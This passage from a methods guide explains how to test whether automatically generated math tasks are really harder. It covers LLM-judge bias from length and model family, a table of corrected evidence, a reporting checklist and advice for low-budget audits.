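Averaging measures that disagree can hide differences in the strength of the evidence. Suppose one curriculum raises the judge's score by 1.2 standard deviations and leaves the human and solver measures unchanged, while another raises all three by 0.4. Both average 0.4, but only the second has good evidence of harder tasks. Adding another judge with the same bias would raise the first curriculum's average to 0.6 and leave the second's at 0.4, so the curriculum with weaker evidence would rank higher.

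Chen and colleagues make a similar point about judges. They measure how often a judge keeps its verdict after a harmless edit, and how often it changes its verdict after an edit that should change it. A judge that never changes its verdict and one that always does would each score 100% on one measure and 0% on the other, so both would average 50% despite being useless. The researchers tested seven real judges that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. These judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Averaging the two results to 63% would hide how often the judges missed important edits.

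### What survives of the invented claim

The invented judge's average score rose by 2.1 points. Subtracting 0.4 for the judge's update, 0.9 for length and 0.3 for family preference leaves 0.5, if the effects add. They probably don't, because in the compression test the extra words raised scores by 1.5 points on the rewrites and only 0.9 on the seeds. Subtracting 1.5 for length instead of 0.9 leaves −0.1. The remaining change also barely depends on how much harder each rewrite was for solver A, so the team should stop using the judge's scores as evidence of difficulty.

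| Invented evidence | At first | After checking (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean score | Up 2.1 points | Between up 0.5 and down 0.1 |
| Solver A's accuracy | Down 21 points | Down 14 points on valid pairs (10 to 18) |
| Solver B's accuracy | Not measured | Down 12 points (8 to 16) |
| Solver C's accuracy | Not measured | Down 1 point with code (−2 to 4), 11 without |
| Mathematicians, lengths matched | Not measured | Rewrite harder in 66% of pairs (58% to 73%) |
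| Training gain over seeds | Not measured | 2.6 points (0.6 to 4.6) |
| Training gain over new tasks of unchanged difficulty | Not measured | 0.7 points (−1.3 to 2.7) |

The solvers and the mathematicians now provide most of the evidence that the rewrites are harder. Their likely errors have different causes. A missed error in an answer key can lower a solver's accuracy, but it can't affect mathematicians who haven't seen the key. A mathematician's habit of assuming that more conditions mean more difficulty can't make a solver fail. Extra calculation could produce both results, though, and solver C's results with code suggest that it did. The team can therefore claim this much:

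On pairs where both tasks are valid, our third-round rewrites are harder than their seeds for three models working without code. Mathematicians also judged the rewrite harder in about two thirds of the pairs they compared. The two sets were about equally hard for one model that could run code, so calculation probably accounts for much of the added difficulty. Training on the valid rewrites improved our small model more than training on the seeds, but we don't know whether the added difficulty contributed.

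The results support "better" only in the sense of more useful for training this model. The rewrites as generated were less correct and less clear than the seeds, with defects in 20% of the audited rewrites compared with 4% of the seeds. The team did not test novelty.

### What to report

Readers can't check a claim like this from two averages. Even in published work on benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A report on an automated curriculum should include:

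1. **Claim:** what "harder" and "better" mean, the smallest difference that matters, the result that would refute each claim, and whether the team wrote all this down before seeing the data.
2. **Generation:** the seeds, the generator's version and prompts, every filter, and the number of tasks each filter removed in each round.
3. **Audit:** how many tasks reviewers solved in each round, whether they could see the key or the round, and separate counts of wrong keys, ambiguous tasks and impossible ones.
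4. **Solvers:** each model's version, tools, token limit and number of attempts; its solve rate on valid tasks in each round, with an interval; and the share of tasks it always or never solved.
5. **Judge:** its version, prompt and model family, when it scored each round, and how its scores changed on padded, compressed and repeated tasks.
6. **People:** who they were, how the team chose the pairs, whether the lengths matched, and every verdict, including "can't tell".
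7. **Training:** all the arms, what the team held equal, the number of runs per arm, the rule for choosing checkpoints, and the results of every round.
8. **Conflicts:** each measure on its own, with any result that counts against the claim.
9. **Data:** the tasks, keys, solver attempts and individual scores, so that someone else can repeat the analysis.

A team with little money should start by auditing 50 seeds and 50 of the latest rewrites, because broken tasks undermine every later test. The audit requires little beyond a few days of skilled work. A sample of 50 is crude, since finding 10 defects would be compatible with a true rate of 11% to 33%, but it is enough to reveal a serious problem.

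Next, the team should run one fixed solver from outside the generator's family on as many seed–rewrite pairs as it can, and check the tasks that the solver fails. If the team wants to cite a judge, the judge should score the seeds, padded seeds and rewrites in one session, which takes only 1,200 short calls for 400 pairs. Human comparisons come after that, and about 85 pairs is a reasonable minimum.

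Training runs should usually come last because they cost the most and, with only a few runs per arm, often can't detect a modest effect. A team that can't afford them can still claim that its tasks are harder, but it should make no claim about their value for training.
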